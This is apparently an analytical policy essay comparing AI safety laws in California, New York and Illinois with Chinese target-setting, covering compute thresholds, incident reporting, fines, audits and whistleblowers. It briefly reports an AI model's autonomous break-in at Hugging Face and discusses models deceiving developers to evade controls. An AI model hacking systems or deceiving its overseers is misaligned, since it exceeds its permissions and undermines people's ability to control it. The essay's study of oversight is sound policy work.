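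California's governor signed the first of these laws in September 2025. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Regulators would have struggled to discover the problem themselves, since AI companies usually keep their training compute secret.

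If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start of a five-year plan would need only about 3 × 10²⁴ at the end. By a review halfway through, the threshold would already be too high by a factor of almost six. Planners would do better to write a yearly update of the measure into the target than to wait for that review.

A lower threshold could instead cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Many of them could be well behind the frontier by then. A fixed number of evaluators would have to spend less time on each model, and officials could easily raise their completion rate with the less capable ones.

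Another approach is to tie the limit to progress in safety instead of a date. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits on their models' capabilities and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

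A limit based on loss has no year-end deadline, so it shouldn't produce a December rush. But a company could make a model more capable without changing its loss, because loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which a model learns to do things like write code and solve science problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is eager to work on shared measures but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The companies would also have to agree on how to measure their ability to monitor AI, which may be harder than measuring the AI's capabilities.

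Governments can revise rules quickly after a shock. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered new AI safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Revising a measure is harder when it has become outdated but nothing has gone wrong yet. California's law provides for this by allowing a state department to advise the legislature on which developers the law should cover, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

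### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that make large AI developers publish safety frameworks, report on catastrophic risks and notify the state of serious incidents. None of these laws sets a numerical safety target. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a comparison by the law firm DLA Piper, finds that Illinois generally chose the stricter version where California's and New York's laws differed.

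| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
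| Maximum fine, repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

California and Illinois also require a report within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

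The Illinois act would not require developers to report most near misses. A reportable incident must usually involve death or injury, or count as a catastrophe, defined as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The act makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Illinois would therefore probably not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in either. As a result, the state will collect little of the evidence that could distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

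Outsiders will also see very little of the evidence the states do collect. California exempts incident reports from its public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and so does Illinois. Illinois will publish anonymous totals once a year from 2029. Confidentiality may make developers more willing to report, but it would prevent the kind of check Fisman and Wang did on death ceilings, which required comparing each province's figure with its limit.

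Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, which makes the framework a little like a binding target. But the developer writes the framework and can change it at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The risk of a fine therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less. When provinces proposed their own energy targets in 2006, the NDRC at least negotiated with any province that offered less than the national average. The Illinois act sets no comparable minimum.

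Publishing the frameworks still helps, because outsiders can compare what companies promised with what they did. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had publicly committed to, including one on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group thinks this may have broken the law.

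### Making honesty cheaper

In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, saying that its products lacked adequate safeguards. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) links the suit to the break-in OpenAI had disclosed in July. Another developer might conclude that it is safer not to disclose incidents. OpenAI probably could not have stayed silent for long, since Hugging Face had already published its account, but many incidents have no outside victim to report them.

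Suppose an AI incident would cost a developer $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers if it became known. If the developer conceals it, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, and the state then adds a $1 million fine. The expected cost of concealment is

0.20 × ($50 million + $1 million) = $10.2 million,

compared with $50 million for an honest report. With the same 20% chance of discovery, the fine would have to reach $200 million before honesty cost no more than concealment. The maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, because the act defines a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million.

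The state could also encourage honesty in other ways. Doubling the chance of discovery would lower the necessary fine to $75 million. If courts and regulators treated honest reports leniently enough to reduce their cost to $10 million, honesty would be slightly cheaper even with the present fine. In this example, protecting honest reports does much more than raising the fine.

The same reasoning applies to a Chinese governor who faces a cap on incidents. If he would lose his promotion by reporting one more incident, but would lose it by concealing the incident only if someone found out, he will be tempted to conceal it. Beijing could stop counting promptly reported incidents against him and dismiss officials who hide them. But a governor who reports one accident after another without preventing any should not be promoted, so a reasonable compromise would be to forgive the first report of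 a fault and penalise a second incident with the same cause.

Employees can help uncover problems. Illinois protects people whose job is to assess or manage serious incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In California, late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

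### Who could measure from outside

Under the Illinois act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It also decides what to redact for security or trade secrets before the state receives the report. DLA Piper notes that the act gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

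A detailed audit could also hurt the developer. Cooley (2026), another law firm, warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. A developer that takes this seriously will prefer an auditor who writes cautiously. China's environment ministry paid its air-quality monitoring firms itself instead of having the monitored cities pay them, but the cities then gave the same firms other contracts. An AI auditor would need to be paid by someone independent of the developer and banned from taking other contracts with the developer.

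It may also be hard to find enough qualified people who are independent of the companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, recommends that the state strengthen its evaluation system and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. By the time the report came out, one of its writers had joined the state agency that receives incident reports, another had joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. These moves were not improper, but they show how small the pool of experts is.

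In China, the state may both own AI developers and evaluate them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the leading AI developer DeepSeek as partly state-owned and a national champion. An official who evaluated its models would be judging a company that other officials want to succeed. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the emergence of a possible alternative evaluator, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese experts founded. To serve the same purpose as the automated air monitors, such a body would need to keep its test questions secret, run the tests on its own computers and send the results directly to Beijing.

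DeepSeek intends to keep publishing its models' weights, so researchers in any country could provide a further check by downloading a model and repeating the official tests, much as Stoerk used satellite data to check sulphur dioxide emissions. If a province reported that a model had passed and three foreign laboratories found that it failed, Beijing would have a good reason to investigate. Researchers could do this only after a model's release, so the check would not cover models that a developer is still testing or using internally, including those that broke into Hugging Face.
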